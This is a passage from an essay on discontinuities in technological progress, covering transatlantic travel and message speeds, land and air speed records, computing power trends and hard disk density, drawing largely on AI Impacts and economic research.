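The first row has little to do with technology. Columbus was not trying to reach America on his first voyage, and on the second he knew where he was going and had an experienced crew. Almost all the data for the next three and a half centuries come from a database of some 36,000 slave voyages. Only three of those set records, and they were so much faster than the rest that they may be errors, so the researchers did not look for jumps in that period.

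The data is much better from 1841, when passenger liners were competing for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. Over the next 68 years, they raised the record from 11 to 26 knots, or about 0.22 knots a year. Then, in June 1919, the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. At the liners' rate of progress, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 360 years. Ten years had already passed since the last record, so the flight was roughly 350 years ahead of the trend. Assuming exponential growth in liner speeds instead, it was about 100 years ahead, which is still on the border of a large discontinuity.

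Aeroplanes themselves had not suddenly become four times as fast. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 mph, which was also the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, Grace calculates, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Even this overstates the aeroplane's lead, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with a liner's average over thousands of miles.

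Early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles, so their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record. Over the next 16 years their speed rose from 30 mph to Alcock and Brown's 122 mph, a gain of about 6 mph a year, while liners gained about a quarter of a mile per hour each year. When the range of aeroplanes reached 1,600 miles, all those years of gains showed up in the record on a single day. This is a threshold crossing, because slow progress on one attribute, range, let the aeroplane compete for the first time on another, ocean-crossing speed.

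The longer a faster-improving technology takes to reach the threshold, the bigger the jump. If aeroplanes had gained speed evenly and could have crossed the Atlantic in 1909, they would have flown at about 65 mph and been some 135 years ahead of the liners. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the flight but suspended it during the First World War. That delay may have made the jump larger, since aeroplanes kept getting faster in the meantime.

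Another flight that year shows how sharp the threshold was. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, a crew flew across the Atlantic in several stages. The longest stage covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, while a record-breaking liner could cross in about five. With slightly too little range to cross nonstop, an aeroplane was slower than a ship instead of four times as fast.

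Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight raised the transatlantic speed record sharply and began a lasting period of faster improvement. By 1958 an airliner had crossed at 486 knots, so the record had risen by an average of nearly 10 knots a year since 1919, more than forty times as fast as when ocean liners held it.

### A missile that could not have been slow

The threshold for missiles was stricter. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts, like a thrown ball. An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile that starts out too slowly falls into the sea. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and assume the best launch angle of 45 degrees, the distance it travels is

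*range = launch speed² ÷ g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, or 2,575 kilometres, a missile needs a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second, or 9,800 knots. About 70% of that carries it forwards and the rest carries it upwards, so its forward speed is about 6,900 knots. The fastest crossing in the weapons data before 1957 was 288 knots. Even the slowest ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic would have been more than 350 years ahead of the trend that AI Impacts used.

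The group also calculated that the missile would have been less than a century ahead only if its forward speed had been under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down after less than 300 kilometres. The R-7 probably averaged around 10,000 knots. Grace roughly estimates that it cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

The 500-year figure is less certain than the physics because it assumes that crossing speeds were rising by 18 knots a year, a rate AI Impacts took from only two records, set in 1937 and 1945. If growth between those records was exponential instead, speed was doubling about every eight years and the R-7 was only about 28 years ahead of the trend. Few forecasters would extrapolate very far from either trend. Still, the missile was about 35 times as fast as the previous record, and nobody looking only at past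 crossings would have expected that by 1957.

A forecaster who was watching rockets might have predicted that weapons would suddenly cross the Atlantic much faster once rockets had the range. Grace argues that this was possible because rocket speeds were visibly rising faster than aircraft speeds. The formula for range supports her argument, since range increases with the square of speed and a rocket therefore needs only three times the speed to go nine times as far. The V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London in 1944 had a range of around 300 kilometres, and about nine times that distance is enough to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest.

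Governments could predict the size of the jump in speed more easily than its timing. Both superpowers started work on long-range missiles in 1946, according to the chronology on RussianSpaceWeb, a site about the history of Soviet rocketry. That year the Soviet government appointed Sergei Korolev as chief designer, and the American company Consolidated Vultee began the project that led to the Atlas missile. Many Americans thought ballistic missiles were the best long-term answer, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The US ICBM Programme*, but doubted that engineers could yet build one that would carry a three-tonne nuclear weapon 9,300 kilometres. The air force turned to cruise missiles, which fly under power like aeroplanes and at similar speeds. Engineers could calculate how fast a ballistic missile would have to be, but not when one would work or whether a slower kind of missile would be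 ready first.

### Telegrams, ships and the length of a message

Until 1858 a message could cross the Atlantic only by ship, which took more than a week. In August of that year engineers completed a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts this cable 2,085 years ahead of trend, and a second cable in 1866 a further 1,335 years ahead.

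Both scores are for a message of 140 characters, a length that the researchers admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily. It makes a great difference. The 1858 cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, or roughly six words an hour. A ship takes just as long to carry one word as a million. According to Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*, the 1866 cable carried six to eight words a minute. At seven words a minute, and with about nine days for a fast steamship, the times compare like this:

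| Length of message | Steamship | 1858 cable | 1866 cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words (about 140 characters) | 9 days | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| 98 words | 9 days | 16 hours | 14 minutes |
| 1,400 words | 9 days | 9½ days | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 10,000 words | 9 days | 68 days | 24 hours |

The first cable was slower than a ship for messages longer than about 1,400 words. It scored 2,085 years, but would have shown no progress if the metric had been a 10,000-word message. It failed after about six weeks, too soon to finish sending a message that long. The 1866 cable would still be about 500 years ahead at that length, but a ship would have been as fast for a text of around 90,000 words, about the length of a novel.

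No single message length is the right one for every purpose. A merchant who wanted to know the price of cotton needed only a few words, so for merchants the jump in 1858 was real while the cable lasted, but a publisher who wanted to send a book to New York gained nothing. A forecaster should therefore settle what people want to send before choosing the metric, because we can learn little from a forecast of short-message speed about how quickly long documents will travel.

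Other metrics for the same technology show no jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuities of more than ten years in the total capacity of Atlantic cables from 1956 to 2018, or in capacity multiplied by distance from 1840 to 2015. A long cable does not score highly on the second measure if it carries only six words an hour. AI Impacts warns of uncorrected errors on the page but thinks they probably do not affect this conclusion.

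The telegraph was also a threshold crossing. Messages had travelled quickly by wire on land for years, and the naval history site Naval Gazing (2026) describes a boom in short undersea cables around Europe, including links from England to Ireland, Belgium and Holland. Longer routes were harder. Engineers tried three times to connect Sardinia to Algeria, and each time the cable ran out a few miles from the African coast. Telegraph signals were already far faster than ships, but they could not affect the Atlantic record until somebody laid a long enough cable. AI Impacts had expected jumps to be more likely for transatlantic message speed than for message speed in general, because the transatlantic measure excludes technologies that work only over short distances or on land.

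The second cable's score is misleading for a different reason. For a short message, the 1866 cable was about 78 times as fast as the first cable, which was only about 32 times as fast as a ship. The second cable still scores lower because the first had raised the average past rate from about 0.2 knots a year to about 26. A higher past rate also reduced the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge's score in years.

### What happened when people stopped trying

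Several of these records have barely improved in decades. Andy Green's land speed record of 763 mph still stood in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *JCB chase hydrogen land speed record with digger engines and world's fastest man* (2026), and by October it was 29 years old. Cobb's record, which seemed long-lived at the time, lasted 16 years.

Lack of money is a large part of the reason the land speed record has stood for so long. Freethink's *Why has no one broken the land speed record for 25 years?* reports that a lack of major funding held back all three projects it describes. North American Eagle ended after the deaths of two of its leading members. Aussie Invader has been building its current car since 2009 and hopes to reach 1,000 mph. The British car Bloodhound reached 628 mph before its owner put it up for sale. Cool Material's *1000 mph Bloodhound up for sale for 11 million*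 explains that the car needed a rocket as well as its jet engine to go much faster, and that the owner could no longer afford the project.

The task is also very difficult. Green, who was to drive Bloodhound, says in Air & Space Magazine's *800 MPH in a Jet-Powered Car* that no jet aeroplane has sustained more than 1,000 mph at low level. More money might therefore have produced a new record by now, but probably not a return to the pace of record-breaking in 1964.

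Companies still fund land speed records to promote their products. JCB, a British maker of diggers, has spent £100 million on hydrogen-burning engines and built a car called Hydromax to promote them. In August 2026 Green drove it at an average of 406 mph, a new hydrogen record according to Motorsport UK's *Hydrogen-Powered Streamliner Establishes New FIA World Land Speed Record at 406.320 MPH* (2026). JCB's earlier diesel car had reached 350 mph in 2006. Funding now goes to records in narrower categories, such as hydrogen power, and Hydromax was about 1 mph slower than Breedlove's jet in 1963.

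A long pause between records also makes the next record a smaller discontinuity. From 1914 to 1997 the land speed record rose by about 7.7 mph a year. If somebody reached 1,000 mph in October 2026, the gain of 237 mph would equal 31 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the 29 years since the last record would leave a discontinuity of two years.

An SR-71 set the speed record for jet aircraft in 1976, at 3.32 times the speed of sound, and New Atlas' *Quarterhorse 2.1 takes flight on way to beating 50-year-old SR-71 record* (2026) describes the record as still unbeaten. If airspeed had continued to rise by 129 mph a year, the record would now be more than 6,000 mph higher. The American startup Hermeus hopes to beat the SR-71's record with a series of prototypes called Quarterhorse, and it is developing the technology for military use. One of them, the Mk 2.1, first flew in March 2026,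 below the speed of sound. The company plans to break the sound barrier with the Mk 2.2 and to attempt the record with the Mk 3, which will need a different engine. The Mk 2.1 has no crew, and a record set by an uncrewed successor would not count in the series AI Impacts used.

The SR-71 set the passenger record for crossing the Atlantic in 1974, and AI Impacts found nothing faster, though it evidently left out spacecraft, whose crews pass over the ocean in minutes. Ordinary travellers have crossed more slowly since airlines retired Concorde in 2003. Even before then, speed across the Atlantic seems to have mattered less than it did to the liner companies. A subsonic airliner set a record for its class in 1979, but the aircraft dated from 1965 and the captain's account makes the attempt sound almost improvised, so someone could probably have set that record years earlier. When nobody is trying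 to break a record, it can fall well behind what existing machines can do, and the next serious attempt may then look like a sudden advance.

AI Impacts sees weak evidence here that jumps are more common on metrics that get less attention. While the liner companies competed for the Blue Riband, their only discontinuity was the *Oregon*'s, which equaled just ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump since then, Alcock and Brown's flight, fits the idea less well, because they were racing several other crews for a valuable prize.

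Weapons and messages have stopped getting much faster for other reasons. AI Impacts believes that modern intercontinental missiles are not much faster than the early ones. A ballistic missile's speed depends largely on how far it has to travel, so builders have little to gain from a faster one. An email now takes about a tenth of a second to arrive by undersea cable, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, and even light takes about a hundredth of a second to cross the Atlantic. Cable companies kept investing, but to increase capacity. The first Atlantic telephone cable carried 36 calls at a time in 1956, and the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988.

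## Computing power

Businesses and governments have paid for better computers every year since the Second World War, and computing is probably the best-known example of smooth progress under sustained investment. The description fits some metrics much better than others. Calculations per dollar and clock speed both grew quickly for decades, but clock speed then nearly stopped rising, while calculations per dollar never paused for long.

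### What people measure

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, is small enough to show how the metrics differ. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists its main figures. The 4004 went on sale in 1971 with 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. Its clock, the signal that sets the pace for all its parts, ticked up to 740,000 times a second. The chip carried out 60,000 instructions a second and used half a watt of power.

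The number of instructions per second depends on two things:

*instructions per second = clock speed ÷ clock ticks per instruction*

The 4004 needed about 12 clock ticks for each instruction. A designer could make a faster chip by speeding up the clock, getting more done per tick, or putting several processors on one chip. The 4004 ran 60,000 instructions per second on half a watt, or 120,000 instructions per joule. Calculations per dollar also depend on what the machine costs to buy and run.

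Moore's law concerns only the number of transistors on a chip. In 1975, Moore lengthened the doubling time he had predicted in 1965 from one year to two. The two-year figure held up well. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, or about one doubling every two years since the 4004. People often use "Moore's law" for computer performance in general, but performance can grow at a different rate. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) found that computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law from 1982 to 2001.

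### From clerks to microprocessors

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected prices and performance for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured computing power relative to a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. No single test suits every machine, so he used addition speed for the early ones and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, for the later ones, then linked the results into one index.

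Linking several tests across a trillionfold improvement could let errors build up. Nordhaus checked this by having a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. In this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion on the linked index.

Nordhaus estimates that the performance of calculating machines improved by only around 3% a year before the 1940s. The manufacturer Burroughs reported in 1909 that a clerk worked six times as fast with one of its adding machines as without it. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, winning four rounds out of five. The slow pace was not due to a lack of customers, since manufacturers went from making about 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s to 780,000 in the 1910s.

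The pace then changed abruptly. A statistical test put the most likely date at 1944, though the data did not clearly distinguish that year from nearby ones. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates for each period into doubling times, after adjusting for inflation.

| Period | Time for calculations per dollar to double | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | over a century | 1.06-fold |
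| 1945–55 | 18 months | 91-fold |
| 1955–65 | 20 months | 70-fold |
| 1965–75 | 23 months | 38-fold |
| 1975–85 | 39 months | 9-fold |
| 1985–95 | 11 months | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | 440-fold |

The first row is the least certain. It is statistically indistinguishable from no progress at all, and Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data before 1945. But nobody could mistake 3% a year for the rates that followed, which averaged 57% a year. (Nordhaus writes this as 45% because he uses logarithmic rates.)

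On a logarithmic chart, the growth of computing power after 1945 looks close to a straight line, even though computing improved nearly 200 times as much in the best decade as in the worst. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Such shifts in pace would have made many forecasts badly wrong, but none of these changes required a single machine far ahead of its time. At a growth rate of 57% a year, even a moderate discontinuity would have required a roughly 90-fold gain at once.

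The 1940s may have brought a discontinuity in computing speed as well as a change in its growth rate. The median machine of that decade was 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900–1939. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4% a year, that gain would have taken about 190 years, but it took about 24. The machines of the 1940s were therefore roughly 165 years ahead of trend, or 90 years if we average the earlier progress back to hand calculation. Because these are medians for groups of machines, we cannot tell whether the gain came from one large jump or several smaller ones. Calculations per dollar rose only about 3.6-fold over the same interval, which suggests that the new machines were fast but very expensive.

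### New technologies under one trend

After 1939, computer builders moved from relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, and then to integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip. The stages overlapped. In Nordhaus's data, transistors start in 1956 and vacuum tubes last until 1961. Each new technology overtook the previous one, as jet cars overtook cars with driven wheels, but the switches left no obvious step in the long-run chart of calculations per dollar.

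However, overtaking explains only part of the growth. Nordhaus's rates imply that calculations per dollar rose about 240,000-fold from 1945 to 1975, while builders were changing from one kind of switch to another. They then rose about 12-million-fold from 1975 to 2006, when nearly all the progress came from improving microprocessors descended from the 4004. Nordhaus remarks on how much the industry achieved with a largely unchanged basic design.

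Speed and cost sometimes improved at very different rates. The median machine of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s and had half the memory, but its calculations cost about one-twelfth as much, probably because the sample now included small personal computers. A forecaster who tracked only speed would have seen little progress in the decade when ordinary people began to buy computers.

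The speed of the largest supercomputers depends on budgets as well as technology, since a rich buyer can connect more processors. The record speed rose from 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006, or about 88% a year. The 2006 machine, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors. Nordhaus suspects that builders tuned the largest supercomputers to the benchmark. He also found that one IBM supercomputer on sale in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

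### Faster than exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth in computing is really exponential. They used record trends for six metrics: how much information people could store in a given volume, how fast they could send it, how fast they could process it, and the same three per dollar. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to each:

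*performance = (1 + λ × (α + β × year))^(1/λ)*

Here α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. With λ at −0.1, for example, it shrinks by about 25 days a year, so a technology whose performance now doubles every ten years would reach a doubling time of zero in about 144 years, when the formula gives infinite performance. The hyperbola that fitted the Royal Navy's ships belongs to the same family, with λ at −3.

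All six estimates of λ were clearly negative, and the team rejected simple exponential growth for every metric. They gave little weight to the dates at which the curves became infinite, because the estimates were very uncertain and infinite performance is physically impossible.

They could not establish which other shape was right. Two exponentials joined at a break, as in Nordhaus's account, scored slightly better than the hyperbola on five of the six metrics, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, but the differences were too small to be decisive. The researchers declined to treat the breaks as technological revolutions, and they cited a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that anyone who chooses where to split a trend can make it support almost any story.

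The choice affects what a forecaster could have known in 1935. A careful observer could have projected the faster pace to come if growth had been speeding up gradually for decades, but not if it sped up suddenly around 1944, because the earlier data would have shown no sign of the change. Nordhaus's figures for the years after 1945 don't fit a steady acceleration very well, since the doubling time lengthened from 18 months to 39 before falling to 11. However, he used all the machines in his sample rather than only the record-holders, so his figures don't directly test the curves that Nagy and colleagues fitted.

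### Why clock speed stalled

Clock speed stopped growing exponentially in 2004, but the number of transistors per chip kept rising. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares an Intel Pentium 4 from 2004 with a later Intel chip that had about 1.4 billion transistors, up from 125 million. The later chip was designed to use less power, and its top clock speed of 4.4 GHz was only slightly higher than the Pentium 4's. Forecasters had expected about 30 GHz by 2010.

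The cause was heat. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors follows a simple formula:

*power = C × V² × F*

*C* is capacitance (roughly how much electric charge each switch has to move), *V* is voltage, and *F* is clock speed. When engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4, they can fit twice as many in the same area, and *C* falls by a factor of 1.4. If they also cut the voltage by a factor of 1.4, *V*² halves, and each switch uses 2.8 times less energy. With twice as many transistors, the chip can then run its clock 1.4 times as fast for the same power. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* describes this as the old pattern for each generation of chips, which came every two or three years. In later generations, the energy per switch only halved. The extra transistors used up that saving, so clock speed had to stay the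 same.

Compounded over five generations, the old rate would increase switching events per joule about 170-fold, and the new rate would increase them 32-fold.

Chips' power consumption had been rising for some time before clock speeds stalled. Horowitz (2014), a chip researcher at Stanford University, explains that in the 1990s designers lowered voltage more slowly than the ideal pattern required and raised clock speed faster. By his account, *V* fell with the square root of transistor size and *F* rose with the square of the shrinkage. When transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4, capacitance (*C*) and *V*² each fall by 1.4 while *F* doubles, so power per transistor hardly changes. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so total power roughly doubles. Designers used power-saving techniques to put off the problem until air cooling was no longer enough. The clock-speed trend therefore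 showed no sign of trouble until it broke, but anyone tracking power consumption would have had a warning.

Chipmakers responded by putting several slower processors, called cores, on each chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that, at least for some applications, several cores can do more work in total than one fast core limited by its power supply. Programs that engineers cannot split into parallel parts gain much less. The council found that the performance of a single processor had abruptly gone from growing exponentially to improving modestly, "if at all". This sudden slowdown happened despite heavy investment by a rich industry that was trying hard to avoid it.

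Buyers who cared about total output saw a smoother trend. Rieber found in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that calculations per dollar kept growing exponentially for years after 2004, though memory chips and hard disks showed weaker trends. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a standard processor benchmark between 2017 and 2024. The results vary widely because manufacturers sell both cheap and expensive systems, but the fitted line rises throughout the period, long after clock speeds had levelled off.

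### Pulses in transistor density

The number of transistors per chip can rise because transistors shrink or because chips get bigger. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tracks transistors per square millimetre to isolate the effect of shrinking. It uses the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild Semiconductor, where Moore directed research, and then from Intel.

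Burg and Ausubel found six pulses of growth in transistor density. In each, density rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then barely changed for at least three. The pulses may correspond to new manufacturing methods. One began around 1971, when Intel introduced a new way of building the part of a transistor that turns it on and off, and another began around the time chipmakers adopted deep-ultraviolet light for printing circuits. Burg and Ausubel suggest that the flat years make economic sense because firms need time to earn back the cost of one generation before they pay for the next.

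These pulses are much too small to count as discontinuities. At the average rate since 1973, density doubled every 33 months, so a tenfold rise would take about nine years. During a pulse it took about six, so chips ended each pulse only about three years ahead of the long-run trend. They returned to the trend during the flat period that followed. The steps are barely visible on a fifty-year chart, but they would have mattered a great deal to a company planning its products for the next three years.

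The evidence for exactly six pulses is only suggestive. A six-pulse curve fits better than a two-part exponential, even after a statistical penalty for its many extra parameters. But the data have only one point a year, and the program used to find pulses favoured stretches where density stayed flat. One firm's release schedule could also produce steps that would not appear in a record trend for the whole industry.

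### The industry roadmap

The trend may have been smooth partly because companies planned for it. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a shared plan, set out what chips were expected to achieve in future years. Such a plan can help keep progress regular, since a chipmaker cannot use smaller transistors until other firms have developed the machines and materials to make them. If all of these firms expect the next generation in two years, each has a reason to be ready by then, because a firm that falls behind will lose customers and one that finishes early may have to wait for the others.

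But not every metric kept to the roadmap's schedule, even though the industry had a common target and strong reasons to reach it. *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, includes a chart of clock speeds up to 2016. According to the chart's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the figures from 2001 onwards came from the roadmap's 2002 update. Rieber points out that actual clock speeds fell well short of those figures.

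Calculations per dollar were already doubling every 18 to 20 months in the two decades before 1965, when Moore made the forecast that became a target. Planning around that target may have made later progress more regular, but it cannot have started the trend.

### More researchers for each doubling

The industry also kept up its pace by employing far more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of between 6% and 7% a year over about 45 years.

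"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If transistor density kept doubling every two years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, productivity fell to one eighteenth of what it was. Assuming that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a team the size of the one that doubled density in two years in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years to double it.

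Chip factories have become more expensive too. Nagy and colleagues cite Jurvetson's estimate that their cost doubles every three years. Over 12 years, that would multiply the cost of a factory by 16, while a two-year doubling would multiply the transistors on a chip by 64. The industry can still profit at those rates, but only if it sells enough chips to pay for each new factory.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the idea that progress has become "harder", asking why we should expect the same effort to produce each new doubling when each adds more than all the earlier ones combined. After 25 doublings, chips are about 33 million times as dense as they were at the start, so the next doubling adds another 33 million times the original density. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher did during the first doubling. Whether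 research productivity has fallen or risen sharply therefore depends on whether we measure percentage growth or the number of transistors added.

Percentages are the better choice for judging Moore's law because the law is itself a claim about doublings, though the objection is fair as a point about the word "harder". By that standard, the steady trend owes much to the growth in research effort. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1970s level, growth in computing power would probably have slowed long ago.

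Such a bend could still have been gradual, with each doubling taking a little more work than the last. We can't tell from an 18-fold rise between two dates whether this happened. Managers may have hired more people when a generation was running late and fewer when it was going well, so density could have risen evenly while progress per researcher jumped about. To find out, someone would have to compare effort and density year by year.

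## Memory and storage density

Computers keep most of their data on magnetic disks and in memory chips, and manufacturers have competed since the 1950s to fit more of it into less space. Between 1956 and 2025 they increased the storage density of disks about a billionfold, and none of the major changes in recording technology put density ten years ahead of trend. Disk density roughly doubled every year around 2000 but grew by only about 6% a year after 2010.

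### Density, capacity and price

Areal density is the number of bits stored per unit of surface. A disk stores its data in circular tracks, so

*areal density = bits per inch along a track × tracks per inch*

IBM's RAMAC of 1956, the first disk drive, stored 100 bits per inch of track and had 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*. Modern disks store more than a trillion bits per square inch. At one trillion, each bit measures about 51 by 13 nanometres, based on figures from Trantham (2026) of the disk maker Seagate. The densities below are in gigabits (billions of bits) per square inch, or Gb/in².

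A drive's capacity can grow without any change in density. Tom's Hardware reported that the largest drives went from 10 terabytes (TB) in 2016 to 20 TB in 2021, while density stayed near 1,100 Gb/in². Manufacturers had mostly put more disks in each drive. Likewise, a memory chip with a larger area holds more bits at the same density.

Price per bit depends on density, among other things. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, point out that if a drive costs the same each year while its density grows, the price per bit falls in proportion. Density growth of 60% a year cuts the price by 37% a year, and growth of 100% halves it.

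The rule that hard drive prices per terabyte fall about as fast as density rises has worked less well since 2010. *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024) gives yearly figures that IBM researchers compiled from public sources. From 2010 to 2023, density grew by about 6% a year, but the average price per terabyte fell by 13% a year, from $100 to about $16. Putting more disks in each drive probably explains part of the difference, since the disks can share one motor and one case.

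### Disk density since 1956

| Period | Growth per year | Density at the end (Gb/in²) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–71 | 50% | 0.00078 | Early improvements to heads and disks |
| 1971–91 | 25–30% | 0.13 | Existing technology matures |
| 1991–97 | 60% | about 2 | Magnetoresistive heads |
| 1997–2003 | about 100% | 35–70 | Giant magnetoresistive heads |
| 2003–10 | roughly 40% | 635 | Perpendicular recording, from 2005 |
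| 2010–23 | 6% | 1,400 | Perpendicular recording nears its limit |
| 2023–25 | 23% | about 2,130 | Heat-assisted recording |

The two accelerations of the 1990s came from better sensors. A disk's head reads and writes the bits. Early heads detected a bit from the current it induced in a coil, and smaller bits gave a weaker signal. A magnetoresistive head uses a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, so it can detect smaller bits. Giant magnetoresistive heads use alternating layers a few atoms thick, whose resistance changes much more.

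By 2005, magnetic bits were so small that they risked flipping on their own and corrupting the data. Engineers can prevent this with a material that is harder to magnetise, but the head may then be too weak to write on it. Perpendicular recording stands the bits on end instead of laying them flat, which roughly doubles the field that the head can apply. The Computer History Museum's *Perpendicular Magnetic Recording arrives* credits this approach with a tenfold gain in density.

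In heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), a drive heats the spot under the head for less than a nanosecond, writes the bit while the material is easy to magnetise, and lets it cool. Engineers at the American company RCA filed a patent on the principle in 1954, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*. Seagate began work on it in the late 1990s but did not ship HAMR drives in quantity until early 2025 (Rosenthal, 2026, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*).

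### How far ahead each step was

IBM's first widely used magnetoresistive drive, from 1991, reached 132 megabits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *Magnetoresistive read-head HDD introduced*. Growth of 25% a year from the 1971 density would have produced about 68 megabits per square inch by then, so the drive was about three years ahead of that trend.

The same page lists a density of 1 Gb/in² for the first giant magnetoresistive drive, released in 1997. Growth of 60% a year since 1991 would have produced more than twice that density, so the figure may be too low. Even at 3 Gb/in², the drive would have been less than a year ahead of that trend.

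Perpendicular recording also began with a small step. Toshiba's first perpendicular drive stored 33% more data per disk than its conventional one, according to CDRinfo. At a growth rate of 40% a year, that gain equals about ten months of progress, before subtracting any time that passed between the two drives.

HAMR comes closest to a discontinuity. The record density reached about 1,800 Gb/in² in 2024, up from 1,400 the year before (Lauhoff and Shahidi 2025, *Data Storage Trends*). That was about four years of progress in one at the earlier rate of 6% a year, which put the record about three years ahead of the trend. The record then rose to about 2,130 Gb/in² in 2025 (Lauhoff and Shahidi 2026, *Data Storage Trends*). If we treat both years as a single step, the step was about five years ahead of the 6% trend. The 2024 IBM slides also give a slower rate for disks since 2012, 4% a year, and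 at that rate the combined step was nearly nine years ahead.

HAMR scores higher than the earlier technologies mainly because progress before it had been slow. In 2000, when the industry was doubling density every year, it would have made the same two-year gain in about seven months.

For the same reason, the years after 2010 are a better test of smoothness than the boom years. With progress at 6% a year, a drive that doubled the record within a year would have been a moderate discontinuity. Disk makers badly wanted such a drive but did not produce one.

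### Laboratory records and products

All the figures above are for products on sale. Laboratory demonstrations reach higher densities before products do, so a forecaster who mixes the two can create a jump that never happened. Hitachi (2006), for example, announced a laboratory density of 345 Gb/in², more than two and a half times that of the densest products at the time. Adding that figure to the product record would have shown a jump equal to nearly three years of progress at 40% a year.

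The laboratory series also had big steps. In the late 1990s, IBM researchers went from 5 to more than 11 Gb/in² in a single year, a result MIT Technology Review described as a great scientific achievement. The result was still less than one year ahead of a trend of 60% growth a year.

Demonstrations used to be a good guide to future products. Grochowski thought it very probable that a product would reach 11.6 Gb/in² by 2001. If products doubled in density every year from about 2 Gb/in² in 1997, they passed that level by about 2000. Hitachi expected its demonstrated density of 345 Gb/in² to reach the market by 2009, and the IBM figures include a product at 380 Gb/in² in 2008.

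The delay was much longer for HAMR, which worked in the laboratory for over a decade before Seagate could manufacture it reliably in quantity. Seagate had demonstrated 1,400 Gb/in² by early 2016, but products did not reach that density until 2023. Rosenthal (2016) notes that in 2013 Seagate projected HAMR drives for 2014, and that in 2016 it planned to ship them in 2017.

### Kryder's law

In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* named the rapid growth of disk density after Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer. People later used the term for the claim that density doubles at least every two years, and for the matching fall in price. The table compares his forecasts with later ones. The 2014 forecast is from an industry roadmap in AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014), and the last is from IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60-terabyte hard drives by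 2028* (2024).

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 400–500 Gb/in² within four years | 530 in 2009 |
| 2005 | 1,000 Gb/in² in about six years | Reached in 2014–15 |
| 2009 | 40 TB on a two-disk laptop-size drive in 2020, for about $40 | Density about one-sixteenth of the level implied |
| 2014 | 10,000 Gb/in² and 100 TB drives by 2025 | About 2,130 Gb/in² |
| 2024 | 40 TB drives by 2025 | Shipping by March 2026 |

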